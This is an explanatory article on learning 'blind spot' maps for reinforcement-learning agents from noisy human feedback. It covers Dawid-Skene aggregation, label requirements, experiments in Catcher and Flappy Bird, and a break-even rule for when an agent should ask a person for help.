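The two probabilities also lead to different expectations about the future. If the agent encounters a situation with ten acceptable labels another 100 times, there is a 92% chance that the situation is safe and the agent makes no errors, and an 8% chance that it is a blind spot and about ten of the 100 actions are wrong. If the agent instead treated 0.8% as a separate risk at each encounter, it would expect the same average number of errors but would put the chance of at least one error at 55%. Because the errors actually come in clusters, an agent that notices the first one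 can prevent the rest.

### From labelled situations to a map

Dawid-Skene produces estimates only for situations that have labels, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a classifier on its results to cover the rest. Each labelled situation becomes a training example with an estimated class, "blind spot" or "safe", and is weighted by the confidence of that estimate. If that confidence is the probability of the chosen class, a situation with an 86% chance of being a blind spot becomes a blind-spot example with a weight of 0.86. One with a 44% chance becomes a safe example with a weight of 0.56, even though it is nearly as likely to be a blind spot as not. Zhao recommends training on the full probabilities instead, which would count such a situation partly towards each class.

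The classifier is a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees. Each tree checks a series of features the agent can perceive, such as whether a vehicle is large and how close it is, and the forest combines the trees' results into one probability. The researchers choose the forest's settings by random search. They train each candidate on two thirds of the data and test it on the remaining third, repeat this so that each third is used once for testing, and keep the settings with the best average F1 score.

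Because blind spots are rare, the researchers *oversample* them, repeating the blind-spot examples until both classes are equally large. With 20 blind spots among 1,000 situations, each would appear 49 times. This stops the classifier from ignoring the rare class, but it also inflates the probabilities, because half the training examples are now blind spots. If a perfectly trained classifier of this kind gives a situation a 50% probability, the true probability would be only 2% if 2% of the original situations are blind spots, or 20% if 20% are.

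To compensate, the researchers hold back 30% of the data from the final training and use it to set the blind-spot model's threshold. They try each possible threshold and keep the one at which the share of flagged situations matches the $\alpha$ that Dawid-Skene estimated. If they held back 300 situations and $\alpha$ were 0.2, they would choose the threshold that flags 60.

The papers call this step calibration, but it is weaker than calibration in the usual sense, where events given a probability of 20% happen 20% of the time. It sets how many situations the agent flags, regardless of how accurate the probabilities are. If Dawid-Skene estimated $\alpha$ as 0.05 when it was really 0.2, the threshold would flag 15 of the 300 situations and miss at least 45 of the 60 blind spots, even if the classifier ranked every situation perfectly. In one set of experiments by Ramakrishnan and colleagues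 (2020), the aggregation separated blind spots from safe situations well but underestimated $\alpha$, so the threshold was too high and the agent did worse with more labels.

A threshold that weighs the harm of an error against the burden of a question would not depend on $\alpha$, but it would need well-calibrated error probabilities. The agent could calibrate them using a small set of situations with known answers. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' output, reports that a limited set of known answers was usually more useful for calibrating the whole panel of graders than for picking out the most accurate ones.

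The finished classifier assigns an error probability to every situation, including those that nobody labelled. The researchers call the result a *blind spot map*. In their fruit-catching game, a situation consists of three numbers (the position of the paddle and the horizontal and vertical position of the fruit), so a developer can plot the map and see where on the screen the agent is likely to fail. For a driving agent, the map might show a cluster of high probabilities around large white vehicles at close range, so an engineer would know where to look for the missing feature.

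Readers of such a map need to know which positions had labels. Demonstrations supplied none right under bad fruit, for example, so the probabilities there are only extrapolated from positions further away. Unless the developer also displays the number of labels, a low probability based on 300 labels looks the same on the map as one based on none.

### How many labels does each situation need?

With one label per situation, the agent can learn only the overall share of unacceptable labels, and many combinations of $\alpha$, $r$ and $f$ produce the same share. Two labels are still too few. Compare two possible worlds:

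- 20% of situations are blind spots, with $r = 0.3$ and $f = 0.05$.
- 50% of situations are blind spots, with $r = 0.2$ and $f = 0$.

In both worlds, 82% of situations receive no "unacceptable" labels out of two, 16% receive one and 2% receive two. No algorithm could distinguish the two worlds from these counts, even with a million situations.

With $n$ labels per situation, the number of unacceptable ones can be anything from 0 to $n$. The shares of situations with each count must add up to 1, so the data supply only $n$ separate numbers, and estimating three unknowns takes at least three labels per situation. Three are also enough in principle. The statistician Teicher studied this question in the 1960s for mixtures of *binomial distributions*, which describe the number of successes in a fixed number of independent trials. A mixture of $m$ of them has a unique solution if there are at least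 $2m-1$ trials per item, according to *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022). *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) adds that this number is also necessary. For two groups, blind spots and safe situations, $2m-1$ is 3. The constrained version has one unknown fewer, so two labels can be enough.

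Three labels per situation are the bare minimum. All three labels are "unacceptable" in 5.5 of every 1,000 situations in the first world above and in 4 of every 1,000 in the second, so an agent would need thousands of situations to detect the difference reliably.

Real data may not provide even the minimum number of labels per situation. Two camera images of a road are never identical, so if every image counted as its own situation, each would have one label. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest grouping similar situations before combining their labels. This increases the number of labels per situation, but a group that is too broad creates new blind spots by combining states that the agent could have told apart.

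The assumed number of groups can also be wrong. Half of the screen in the fruit game matched the simulator exactly, and there the agent and a perfect player always chose the same action. In the other half, their actions sometimes differed even in safe situations. The data thus contained three groups: safe situations without mismatches, safe situations with some, and blind spots. Dawid-Skene had to sort these into two groups, so it separated the situations without mismatches from the rest and classed many safe situations as blind spots. The task was easier with a less skilled player, who picked any acceptable action at random. Mismatches then appeared across all the safe situations, which made them look more like a single group. A model with three groups is the obvious alternative, but by Teicher's formula it needs at least five labels per situation.

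Later work has dealt with scarce labels mainly by adding outside information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combines labels from two language models, too few for Dawid-Skene on its own. The researchers started the algorithm from 400 human-labelled examples and added prior assumptions that favour accurate labellers over inaccurate ones. For blind spots with a low $r$, a prior that most labels match the true class would push the estimate of $r$ in the wrong direction.

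Another approach is to estimate fewer quantities. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) combined five language models' scores in several ways and compared the results with human ratings. On 1,600 news summaries, Dawid-Skene's results had a rank correlation of 0.555 with the human ratings, against 0.521 for a plain average. On samples of 50 summaries, the gap shrank to 0.529 against 0.526, because Dawid-Skene had to estimate a separate error table for each model from little data. Ahn's method instead describes each model by how sharply its scores respond to quality and where it draws the line between one grade and the next. On a five-point scale, this takes 5 numbers per model, whereas an error table has 25 cells. The method's correlation on the small samples was 0.550. Blind-spot detection has less to gain from this approach, because it uses two labels and one shared matrix and so already has few numbers to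 estimate.

### Labels that repeat each other

The E step multiplies one factor for each label, which is correct only if the labels are independent given whether the situation is a blind spot. Labels from a single encounter are not independent in this way. Suppose 200 of 1,000 situations are blind spots with $r = 0.1$, and the car meets each situation once but records ten labels. The danger is present in about 20 situations, where all ten labels are "unacceptable", and every label in the other 980 is "acceptable". Dawid-Skene can fit these data perfectly with $\alpha = 0.02$, $r = 1$ and $f = 0$. It would then give the 980 situations zero probability of being blind spots, although 180 of them are. Counting one label per encounter would prevent this false certainty but leave too few labels to fit the model.

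Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured the same problem in language models. They had seven language models judge 250 answers to reasoning questions, ten times each under three sets of instructions. They then fitted a statistical model with one shared pair of error rates, much like the blind-spot version of Dawid-Skene. Repeated judgements of the same answer were so similar that ten of them carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, measured on the part of the data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The fitted model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of language model, instructions and dataset. Its 95% intervals for the rate at which a language model accepted wrong answers never contained the true rate.

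Their remedy replaces each binomial distribution with a *beta-binomial*, which lets the rate vary from item to item around an average. One extra number, $\rho$, measures how strongly labels for the same item resemble each other. With $n$ labels per item, the equivalent number of independent labels is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho},$$

which can never exceed $1/\rho$. On the balanced data, the new 95% intervals contained the true rate of wrongly accepted answers in about 90% of cases. The extra unknown raises the requirement to five labels per item for almost all parameter values, and in simulations with very strong correlation the model still underestimated the error rates.

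Zhang and Martinez also tested the effect of revealing the truth for 10% of the items. In the settings where the language models accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, this cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 0.122 to 0.027. The researchers chose the revealed items to mirror the true proportions, so a random selection would help less. Revealing the truth did not improve the ranking of individual items, but a better estimate of the overall share would still be useful to an agent whose threshold depends on $\alpha$. Known answers are harder to obtain for blind spots, because proving a situation safe requires checking every underlying state.

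Labellers who share a weakness can also make the same mistakes, as when three supervisors all watch the same foggy recording. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give an example with three labellers where a method that assumes independence gives the wrong answer a probability close to 1, even though it uses the correct error rate for each labeller. They also prove that a method that ignores dependence can keep making errors at a fixed rate however many labellers are added, even if each is better than chance. Their remedy is the Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets, in which one labeller's vote can make the same vote from another more or less likely. It improved on the classical methods in tests on relevance, toxicity and summary quality, but it needs more data because it has to estimate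 a dependence for every pair of labellers.

### Rare dangers and single mistakes

Dawid-Skene assumes that all blind spots share one $r$. If $r$ is 0.1, thirty acceptable labels lower the probability of a blind spot from 20% to 1%. But suppose the danger in one situation is present only once in 1,000 encounters. Thirty encounters would then pass without an objection 97% of the time, so the correct probability is still above 19%. The algorithm therefore underestimates the probability of a blind spot when the danger is rare, even though the worst-case definition of a blind spot is meant to include rare dangers.

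The beta-binomial also helps here because it lets $r$ differ between blind spots. If $r$ averages 0.1 but varies widely ($\rho = 0.5$), ten acceptable labels leave a 16% chance of a blind spot and thirty leave 14%, compared with 8% and 1% if $r$ is fixed at 0.1. Most blind spots with only acceptable labels are then very rarely dangerous, so twenty more acceptable labels barely lower the probability. GLAD is an alternative that gives each item its own difficulty, but *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out that it assumes symmetric errors, meaning that labellers are equally likely to mislabel either class. Errors in blind-spot labels are inherently asymmetric. In the constrained version, none of the labels for safe situations are misleading, but most of the labels for blind spots are.

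The constrained version also shares the one-label rule's weakness, because a single needless objection permanently marks a situation as a blind spot. Allowing for even a few mistakes greatly changes the estimate. If a situation has one objection among 100 labels, with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $r = 0.1$, the probability of a blind spot is 100% when $f = 0$. It falls to 0.02% when $f = 0.005$, or one needless objection in 200 safe moments, because a blind spot with that $r$ would draw about ten objections on average.

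Neither figure is safe to act on. A jumpy supervisor could object once in 100 times in a safe situation, and a perfect supervisor would object just as often if one white vehicle in 100 were an ambulance. No method that uses only the counts can distinguish these cases, so someone has to check the vehicle in the recording.

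## How well did the method work in experiments?

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple video games in 2018 and extended the tests in 2020. In each game, the agent trained on one version and then played another that represented the real world and had a feature the agent could not perceive. The method found blind spots almost perfectly when the labels came from random states. It did much worse with demonstrations and corrections, the kinds of feedback people can realistically give. Asking for help at the predicted blind spots still raised the agent's score in most settings.

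### Two games with a hidden feature

In *Catcher*, the fruit-catching game mentioned earlier, each fruit falls straight down from a random position at the top of the screen, and the agent moves its paddle left or right or keeps it still. In the training version, every fruit is good and the reward is $W - |x_p - x_f|$, where $W$ is the width of the screen and $x_p$ and $x_f$ are the horizontal positions of the paddle and the fruit. This reward is highest when the paddle is directly under the fruit. In the changed version, the left half of the screen works as before, but some of the fruits on the right half are bad. The reward for a bad fruit is $|x_p - x_f|$, so the agent should move away from it, and the agent loses 100 points if the paddle is directly underneath. The agent cannot tell the two types apart, so it moves under bad fruit too.

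In *Flappy Bird*, the agent steers a bird through the gap between two pipes by either moving it up or letting gravity pull it down. The agent earns 10 points for getting past a pipe, loses 10 for crashing and gains 0.1 whenever the bird is above a certain height, so it learns to fly high and swoop down into the gap. The changed version has steel pipes and copper pipes, and a copper pipe close to the ground can cause a heavy wind. The bird should approach such a pipe low, and approaching it high costs 100 points. The agent perceives the heights of the pipes, the bird's height and speed, and the distance to the pipe, but not what the pipe is made of.

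To build the oracle, the researchers trained a second agent on the changed version with the hidden feature visible. They used its best action in every state for demonstrations and the expected loss from every other action for judgements. For the lenient oracle, they ranked all possible mistakes by expected loss and counted those above the 95th percentile in Catcher and the 70th in Flappy Bird as unacceptable. They chose these percentiles because the results seemed intuitive for each game. Different percentiles would have changed which situations were blind spots.

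The experiments compared Dawid-Skene with two baselines: a majority vote, and *all labels*, which skipped aggregation and gave the classifier every label as a separate training example. The *all labels* baseline treats the share of unacceptable labels as the share of blind spots. If 20% of situations are blind spots and one label in ten for a blind spot is unacceptable, only 2% of all labels are unacceptable (ignoring false alarms), and a threshold that matches this 2% flags far too few situations.

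### How many blind spots did it find?

The researchers compared the method with the baselines on the two types of feedback with action mismatch noise, where they expected Dawid-Skene to help most. They ran the comparison 25 times and weighted the F1 scores by how often the agent's own policy visits each situation, so a miss in a common situation lowered the score more than one in a rare situation.

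With random states, Dawid-Skene did much better than both baselines, whether the oracle was strict or lenient. The majority vote mostly predicted "safe". With demonstrations, all the scores fell. Dawid-Skene still did well against both baselines when the oracle was strict, but it only equalled the majority vote when the oracle was lenient, which was the hardest of the realistic cases. The papers don't test a simple cut-off between a single objection and a majority, so it is unclear how much of the gain required Dawid-Skene rather than a better-chosen cut-off.

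The next table gives the full method's F1 scores in Catcher for each type of feedback. "Seen" situations had labels, and the classifier had to generalise from them to "unseen" ones.

| Feedback type | Strict, seen | Strict, unseen | Lenient, seen | Lenient, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states with judgement | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random states with action mismatch | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
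| Demonstrations with review | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations with action mismatch | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

Random sampling spreads the labels evenly over all situations, so Dawid-Skene can recover the rates that produced them. Under the strict oracle, scores were nearly the same with and without action mismatch noise, and under the lenient oracle they were slightly higher with it. Both types of random feedback scored lower with the lenient oracle because it leaves fewer blind spots to learn from.

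The scores for demonstrations and corrections are lower because of the sampling bias described earlier. A perfect player avoids bad fruit, so demonstrations contain no labels for the nearby positions that the agent's own policy reaches. In Flappy Bird, a demonstration shows the bird flying low towards a copper pipe, so the agent gets no labels for when the bird is too high.

Corrections also have this problem when the oracle is strict, even though the agent itself is playing. A strict oracle intervenes at the first departure from the best action, so a corrected game follows nearly the same path as a demonstrated one. This explains why all three realistic types scored between 0.45 and 0.49. A lenient oracle lets the agent continue until its action is very dangerous, so the labels come from more useful situations. With the lenient oracle, the F1 score for corrections on seen situations rose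 from 0.48 to 0.64, while the scores for demonstrations fell sharply.

Reviewing the demonstrations to remove false alarms made the results even worse, although it made the labels more accurate. With a lenient oracle, most mismatches far from bad fruit are harmless, and the demonstrations never went close enough to bad fruit to record the harmful ones. Few unacceptable labels remained, so the method estimated the share of blind spots poorly and its F1 score on seen situations fell to 0.08.

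### Did asking for help improve the score?

To test the finished model, the researchers let the agent play the changed games with the oracle available. Whenever the model flagged a situation, the agent asked for the best action, took it, and then went back to its own policy. They compared this agent with one that never asked and one that always asked. These are the results for Flappy Bird:

| Agent | Score, strict oracle | Asked | Score, lenient oracle | Asked |
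|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never asks | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Trained on corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |
| Trained on demonstrations with action mismatch | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Trained on demonstrations with review | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |

With corrections from a lenient oracle, the agent asked 14% of the time and closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking. If questions at random moments were all equally useful, 14% of them would close only about 14% of the gap, so the model seems to have directed its questions well. (The researchers did not include an agent that asked at random, which would have settled the point.)

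The losses are still large. An agent that always asks scores about 12.7, roughly the reward for getting past one pipe, which suggests the scores are totals per game. If so, a score of −125 means the agent incurred more than one 100-point penalty per game on average. That is much better than never asking, but it would not be safe enough for a car.

An agent trained with reviewed demonstrations from a lenient oracle did worse than one that never asked for help. The demonstrations began with the bird flying low, and the review marked the agent's different choices in those early situations as acceptable. The agent therefore climbed without asking and reached heights that no demonstration had covered, where the model had no labels to help it predict errors. This explains a bad score, but not one 57 points below that of the agent that never asked. The few questions the agent did ask may have kept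 the bird in the game long enough to collect more penalties, or some of the difference may be chance, which can't be ruled out because the published table has no margins of error.

In Catcher, a model that detected blind spots poorly could still be useful. When trained on unreviewed demonstrations from a lenient oracle, the model had an F1 score of only 0.21 on seen situations, yet the agent scored well above one that never asked for help. The model treated every mismatch as a danger, including harmless ones far from the fruit. These false alarms made the agent ask many questions, but the oracle told it to move away at those positions, so it never came near the bad fruit.

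The agent trained on corrections asked for help less often in Catcher but also scored lower. It did poorly when a game started close to a blind spot, where corrections had given it no labels, so it had not learned to leave.

Ranking models by F1 can give a different order than ranking them by reward, because F1 measures how well a model classifies each situation separately, while reward in a game depends on the whole sequence of actions. For example, one question at the right moment can make the next ten situations irrelevant.

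### Why could better detection lower the reward?

In their 2020 paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues also dropped the assumptions that the player giving demonstrations always chooses the best action and that the agent is fully trained. They tested the less skilled player described earlier, who picks any acceptable action at random, and an agent that had trained for only a limited time. The table shows the results in Catcher with 50,000 labels.

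| Player giving demonstrations | Agent's training | Dawid-Skene accuracy | F1, seen | F1, unseen | Reward | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Full | 0.477 | 0.134 | 0.258 | 44.9 | 29% |
| Less skilled | Full | 0.929 | 0.628 | 0.396 | −9.7 | 15% |
| Perfect | Limited | 0.388 | 0.333 | 0.332 | 53.9 | 51% |
| Less skilled | Limited | 0.944 | 0.481 | 0.295 | 17.7 | 9% |

For a fully trained agent, using the less skilled player raised Dawid-Skene's accuracy from 0.48 to 0.93 and improved both F1 scores, but reduced the reward from 44.9 to −9.7.

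In this case, Dawid-Skene separated the two classes well but underestimated $\alpha$, the share of situations that are blind spots. This made the threshold too high, so the agent asked for help about half as often as before.

With the perfect player, Dawid-Skene instead classed many safe situations as blind spots. These were all on the half of the screen with bad fruit, so the agent asked for help too often, but on the correct side.

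The researchers checked this explanation in two ways. They first measured how well each classifier ranked situations, regardless of the threshold, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen blind spot gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen safe situation, and guessing gives 0.5. The classifier trained on the perfect player's demonstrations reached only 0.6, while the one trained on the less skilled player's reached 0.96. The researchers then gave both classifiers the true value of $\alpha$, which a real agent would not know. With this value, the agent that had learned from the less skilled player earned much more than the other. Its classifier already separated blind spots from safe situations well, but the agent couldn't make good use of this with its earlier threshold.

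A realistic version of this fix combined both kinds of demonstration. The agent used 33% of its labels on the perfect player to get a cautious estimate of $\alpha$, and 67% on the less skilled player to get a good ranking. It did much better than with the less skilled player alone. The fix works because the estimate of $\alpha$ happens to be cautious in this game, so it may not work in other games.

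With limited training, the agent differed from a perfect player so often that many safe situations received only "unacceptable" labels, and no method could recognise them as safe from those labels. The agent then asked for help 51% of the time and earned the highest reward in the table. Part of that reward is an artefact of the game, because an agent that is bad at moving under fruit is also bad at moving under *bad* fruit, so it loses less even if it never asks.

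Ramakrishnan and colleagues wrote in their abstract that relaxing both assumptions helped their models perform better. Dawid-Skene's accuracy and the F1 scores did improve compared with the original perfect player and fully trained agent, but the reward dropped from 44.9 to 17.7. The agent also asked for help 9% of the time instead of 29%, so which result is preferable depends on how important it is to avoid questions.

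### Two repairs for missing labels

To find out how much the lack of labels near blind spots weakens learning from corrections, the researchers collected labels in Catcher while the agent followed its own policy without being steered away. The resulting model did much better, which confirmed that the missing labels caused the weakness. Collecting data this way with a real car would be unsafe.

The repair predicts these missing labels. The agent uses the ordinary corrections to estimate a *transition model*, which predicts the situation that follows from a given situation and action. Whenever the agent receives the label "unacceptable", it uses this model to predict where its own policy would have taken it over the next few steps, and marks those situations as unacceptable too. For example, if a person takes the wheel as the car approaches an ambulance, the car would also mark positions closer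 to the ambulance as unacceptable. In Catcher, this raised the reward to about the level of the unsafe experiment. In Flappy Bird, it brought the agent's score closer to that of an agent that always asks.

Some of the predicted situations may actually be safe. With the constrained version of Dawid-Skene, one wrongly spread label would be enough to mark such a situation as a blind spot. The researchers accept a small number of these errors in exchange for a more cautious agent. They also suggest giving labels less weight the farther they spread.

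A later study, *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), tested how far to spread a label. Its method predicted where a simulated car would go if it continued with the action that made a person intervene, then trained the car to prefer the person's action in the first few predicted situations as well. Success rates rose as the reach increased from two steps to four (0.4 seconds of driving), then levelled off and eventually fell. A longer reach covers more of the risky situations, but the action the person chose at the start becomes less likely to be right further on. With a real person supervising, the car reached its destination in 76% of test drives after 10,000 steps of training, compared with 46% for the best of the other methods. The method used these labels to improve the car's policy rather than to map its errors, so they would not help with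 a danger that the car cannot perceive.

The other repair adds corrections to demonstrations. In Catcher, the researchers started with 250 labels from demonstrations and gradually added labels from corrections. The F1 score on seen situations improved considerably, and the agent earned much more reward than with demonstrations alone. The corrections in the reward test included spread labels, so that gain in reward came from both repairs together. In Flappy Bird, starting from 1,000 demonstration labels, the reward also improved. A self-driving car, for example, would first learn from ordinary human driving, then ask for a limited period of supervised driving.

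In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let a robot choose which types of feedback to request, including approval of single actions, corrections, demonstrations and rankings. The robot selects the situations where earlier feedback most contradicted its predictions, then picks a type of feedback based on how informative that type has been, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to provide it. The method learned from fewer labels in four simulated tasks, but it assumes that feedback is immediate and accurate.

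### What happens with real people and larger worlds?

The 2020 paper did not test the method with feedback from real people, corrections that arrive late, or large or continuous state spaces. Each situation was described by only three numbers in one game and five in the other. Later studies have tested all three conditions, but with other methods. None of them uses Dawid-Skene to combine real people's conflicting labels about an agent.

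In the group's own experiment with people, the participants had the blind spots instead of the agent. Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, asked people to memorise a menu and prepare the dishes in a kitchen where salt and sugar were indistinguishable. A program that knew the true state successfully inferred which features the people could not perceive, and separated the resulting errors from ordinary slips such as a forgotten ingredient. The experiment did not test how well people could label an agent's actions.

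People who supervise an agent object for reasons other than real errors. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and took over when they disliked what it was doing. They tended to intervene when the robot's progress stalled. Depending on the participant and task, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. This casts doubt on the constrained version of Dawid-Skene, which assumes that safe situations never receive objections. It does not prove that the robot's action was acceptable whenever the correction was no better, since both may have been poor.

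The lack of an intervention is also doubtful evidence that a person approves of the robot's action. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) points out that earlier methods treat it as an endorsement and don't account for the possibility that a robot's own behaviour changes how much people tolerate. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) found that many corrections come very late, and that the decision to intervene depends on the robot's preceding motion as well as its current state. The same action in the same state can therefore get different labels depending on how the robot moved beforehand. The blind-spot method would attribute such a conflict to a hidden danger or a false alarm, because it assumes that a judgement depends only on the state and the action.

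Agents perform worse when they learn from late corrections. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) trained a simulated humanoid on corrections from a program, varying the delay but keeping the number of corrections the same. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. They also had people supervise a simulated car. Some people failed to react in time, and others saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover. One training method treats moments as good if they come well before an intervention. On a motorway, a car trained with this method crashed or left the road in every test drive.

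The proposed remedy is to ask people how late each intervention was, on a four-point scale from a minor mistake to a crash that has already happened. The car then learns which of the preceding actions were probably at fault. This reduced the failure rate on the motorway to 34%, while the other methods failed at least 83% of the time. With rougher information about the delays, the failure rate was 58%. The gain was small at a simulated intersection, where the method failed 40% of the time, against 44% for the best alternative. A blind-spot model could use the same information to move an "unacceptable" label back to the situation where the mistake was made.

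Continuous actions require another change, because two steering angles are almost never exactly equal and a simple comparison would record a mismatch at nearly every moment. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) counts a mismatch only if the squared difference between the agent's action and the person's exceeds a tolerance. The agent learns from these mismatches to predict when a person would step in, and asks for help at those moments. It needed about 40% less human effort than a method that asks when the agent is uncertain. The tolerance works like the lenient oracle's cut-off, so a poor choice of tolerance would bring back the false alarms.

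Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, tested the closest counterpart to a blind-spot model in a larger world. They trained a robot to use camera images to recognise situations like those just before a person had intervened. The robot predicts 200 possible futures, each ten steps long, and asks for supervision if they look unfamiliar or likely to fail. On a physical robot that packed coffee pods, the robot and its supervisor together succeeded in 92.5% of attempts after three rounds of training, compared with 57.5% for a leading alternative. But the warnings often came at the wrong moments. Of all the moments that either the robot or a person marked as failures, both marked only 21% to 32%, depending on the task. The three comparison methods scored 4% to 20%.

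## When is it worth stopping to ask?

Whether an agent should ask for help depends on how likely it is to make an error, how bad the error would be, and how much trouble it is to ask. For example, an agent might reasonably accept a 1% chance of scratching a bumper but not a 1% chance of blocking an ambulance.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that a question costs $c$, which covers the person's time and the delay, that an error costs $L$, and that a correct action costs nothing. Assume for now that the person always gives the right answer. If the agent's next action is wrong with probability $e$, acting costs $eL$ on average, while asking costs $c$. The agent should therefore ask if

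$$eL > c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad e > \frac{c}{L}.$$

Acting and asking cost the same at $e = c/L$, so this is the best threshold for asking. A higher threshold would make the agent sometimes act when asking would cost less, and a lower one would make it sometimes ask when acting would cost less. Only the ratio matters, so we can decide how many questions are worth asking to avoid one error without putting a sum of money on the error.

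DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove the same rule in *Act or Escalate?* for language-model agents that either carry out their own decision or pass it to a person. They state the rule in terms of confidence, $p = 1 - e$, so the agent should act only if $p$ is at least $1 - c/L$. They define the right decision as the one the person prefers, so the person cannot be wrong in their model.

In an earlier example, ten acceptable labels left a 0.8% chance that the agent's next action would be wrong. If an error is as bad as asking 100 questions, the threshold is 1% and the agent should act, because the expected harm of acting equals that of asking 0.8 questions. If an error is as bad as asking 1,000 questions, the threshold is 0.1% and the agent should ask, because the expected harm of acting equals that of asking 8 questions. Acting and asking are equally good when an error is as bad as asking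 125 questions.

The same situation had an 8% chance of being a blind spot, but that is the wrong number to compare with the threshold. At an error cost of 100 questions it would make the agent ask, paying one question to avoid an average loss of 0.8. (An answer also gives the agent a new label, which may justify some extra questions early on. The rule leaves that benefit out.)

A cut-off of 50%, which makes the agent ask when it is more likely to be wrong than right, is correct only if an error is exactly twice as bad as asking a question, because only then does $c/L$ equal one half. If an error is 1,000 times as bad as asking, an agent with a 50% cut-off would still act with a 40% chance of error, even though the average loss from acting would be 400 times the loss from asking.

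The price of a question matters just as much. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, apply a version of the rule to a robot that has failed at a task and has to choose a repair. A wrong repair costs as much as ten retries. If a question costs one retry, the robot should ask whenever its confidence in its own diagnosis is below 82%. At a price of six retries the figure drops to 24%, and at ten the robot should never ask. (These figures allow for a person who is sometimes wrong.)

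The rule compares average losses, so it depends on the error rate, which the worst-case definition of a blind spot ignores. A rare danger can still justify asking if $L$ is large enough. If one large white vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, asking about every one of them is worthwhile only if an error is more than 1,000 times as bad as a question. The rule doesn't help a developer who would accept any number of questions to avoid one error, because an infinite $L$ makes the agent ask whenever it is less than certain.

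### What do biased probabilities cost?

The rule needs an accurate $e$. Suppose an agent's confidence is always $\mu$ higher than $p$, its true probability of being correct. It then acts whenever $p$ is at least $1 - c/L - \mu$, instead of $1 - c/L$. Between these two thresholds, it acts when it should ask. If $p$ is $u$ below the correct threshold, the error probability is $c/L + u$, so the expected loss from acting is $uL$ higher than from asking.

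A larger bias therefore adds more wrong decisions, and the added ones cause the largest losses. The same is true of an underconfident agent, which asks when it should act. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected loss rises with the size of the bias in either direction. If all levels of confidence are equally common and the shifted threshold stays between 0 and 1, the average extra loss per decision is $L\mu^2/2$, so doubling the bias quadruples it.

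Overconfidence is far worse than underconfidence when errors do serious harm. If an error is as bad as asking 1,000 questions, the agent should act without asking only when it is at least 99.9% confident. An agent that overestimates its chance of being right by five percentage points will act when that chance is as low as 94.9%, where the expected harm equals that of asking 51 questions. If the agent instead underestimates its chance by five points, its estimate never exceeds 95%, so it always asks and wastes at most one question per decision.

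Oversampling gives the classifier in the blind-spot work a large bias, which a developer has to correct before using the break-even rule. The correction multiplies the classifier's odds by $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of situations that are blind spots. Suppose $\alpha$ is 2% and the classifier gives a situation a 90% probability of being a blind spot, or odds of 9 to 1. The corrected odds are $9 \times 0.02/0.98$, or about 0.18, which is a probability of 16%. If the danger is present in one in ten encounters with a blind spot, the next action has about a 1.6% chance of being wrong. The agent should then ask if an error is as bad as 100 questions, but act if it is only as bad as 50.

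### A threshold that ignores costs

Ramakrishnan and colleagues matched their threshold to the estimated $\alpha$, without weighing the harm of a mistake against the burden of a question. Both the 2018 and the 2020 paper leave that trade-off to future work, and the 2020 paper suggests that an agent could decide better if it knew how the two compare.

With their choice, the agent flags the same situations whether an error is as bad as two questions or 1,000. If 20% of situations are blind spots, the agent flags the 20% with the highest probabilities of being one. A situation with an 8% chance would normally fall outside that group, so the agent would act there without asking, even if an error were as bad as 1,000 questions. But it would ask every time it encountered a known blind spot, even if the danger appeared only once in 1,000 encounters and an error were only as bad as 100 questions.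 Each question would then prevent, on average, a tenth as much harm as it caused.

Which agent does best in their Flappy Bird results depends on the penalty for asking. The scores include no such penalty, so the agent that always asks does best. Suppose that asking at every step of a game loses $K$ points, and that all games are equally long. With a lenient oracle, the agent that always asks would score $12.66 - K$. The agent trained on corrections, which asked 14% of the time, would score $-125.44 - 0.14K$, and the agent that never asks would stay at $-316.17$. Among these three, always asking is best if $K$ is below about 160 points, and never asking is best if $K$ is above about 1,360. The blind-spot model is worth using when $K$ is between those values.

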